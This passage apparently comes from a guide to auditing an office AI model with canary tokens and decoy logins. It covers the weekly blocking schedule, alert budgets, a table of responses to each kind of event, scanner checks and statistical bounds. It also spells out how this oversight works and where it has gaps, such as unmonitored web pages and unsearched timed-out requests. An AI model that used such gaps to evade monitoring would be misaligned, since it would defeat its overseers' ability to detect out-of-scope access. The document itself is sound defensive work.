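In week 3, the office turns on blocking for the payroll and registry tokens, and the mail program starts holding any message that contains a decoy record. The other tokens stay silent. The auditor also sends a few decoy logins straight to the model with no tools attached, a small version of the regular tests that OpenRouter plans for its providers.

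In week 4, the auditor rotates one payroll token as a drill and has a colleague trigger ten tokens at times the staff don't know. The report comes out on the last working day, whatever the results.

That report should start with what the tokens cover. They cover the mailbox, the wiki, memory, the travel agent and the payroll folder, but not most of the web, because the office can't plant tokens in strangers' pages. The report should also give the share of requests that the scanner searched. If 100 of every 4,000 requests timed out and went through unsearched, that share is 97.5%.

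The alert budget is two hours a week, enough for eight alerts at 15 minutes each. If benign triggers use it up two weeks in a row, the auditor moves or retires the token that caused the most. Alerts for outgoing decoy records and attempts to use a decoy login do not count towards the budget, because staff investigate all of them.

| Event | Automatic action | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll token in a request | Record in weeks 1 and 2, then block | Compare the reading with the task's written scope. If it was out of scope, find what led the assistant there and arrange comparison runs. |
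| Decoy record in an outgoing email | Hold the message | Check the recipient, then search the other sinks for the same token. |
| Attempt to use a decoy login | Alert the auditor at once | Compare tokens with overlapping routes, then rotate the login. |
| Registry token in a request | Block | Remove the assistant's access to the registry, then rotate every token it could have read. |
| Mailbox token in a request | Count | Do nothing unless the weekly count falls to zero. |
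| Failed positive control | Alert the auditor at once | Repair the fault and leave out all tasks since the last successful control. |

The mailbox tokens also serve as a check on the scanner. The assistant reads mail every day, so if the scanner finds no mailbox tokens for a week, almost certainly either the search has stopped working or the mail connection has changed.

The last rule affects how much the office can conclude at the end of the month. Suppose a control succeeds on Monday morning and the next one fails on Wednesday morning. Nobody knows when the scanner broke, so the auditor excludes the 400 tasks in between, along with any that run before the repair. If the auditor fixes the scanner straight away and no payroll token fires in the remaining 3,600 tasks, then with d = 0.8 the bound is about 0.1% of tasks. With weekly controls, the auditor could have had to exclude up to 1,000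 tasks for the same fault.
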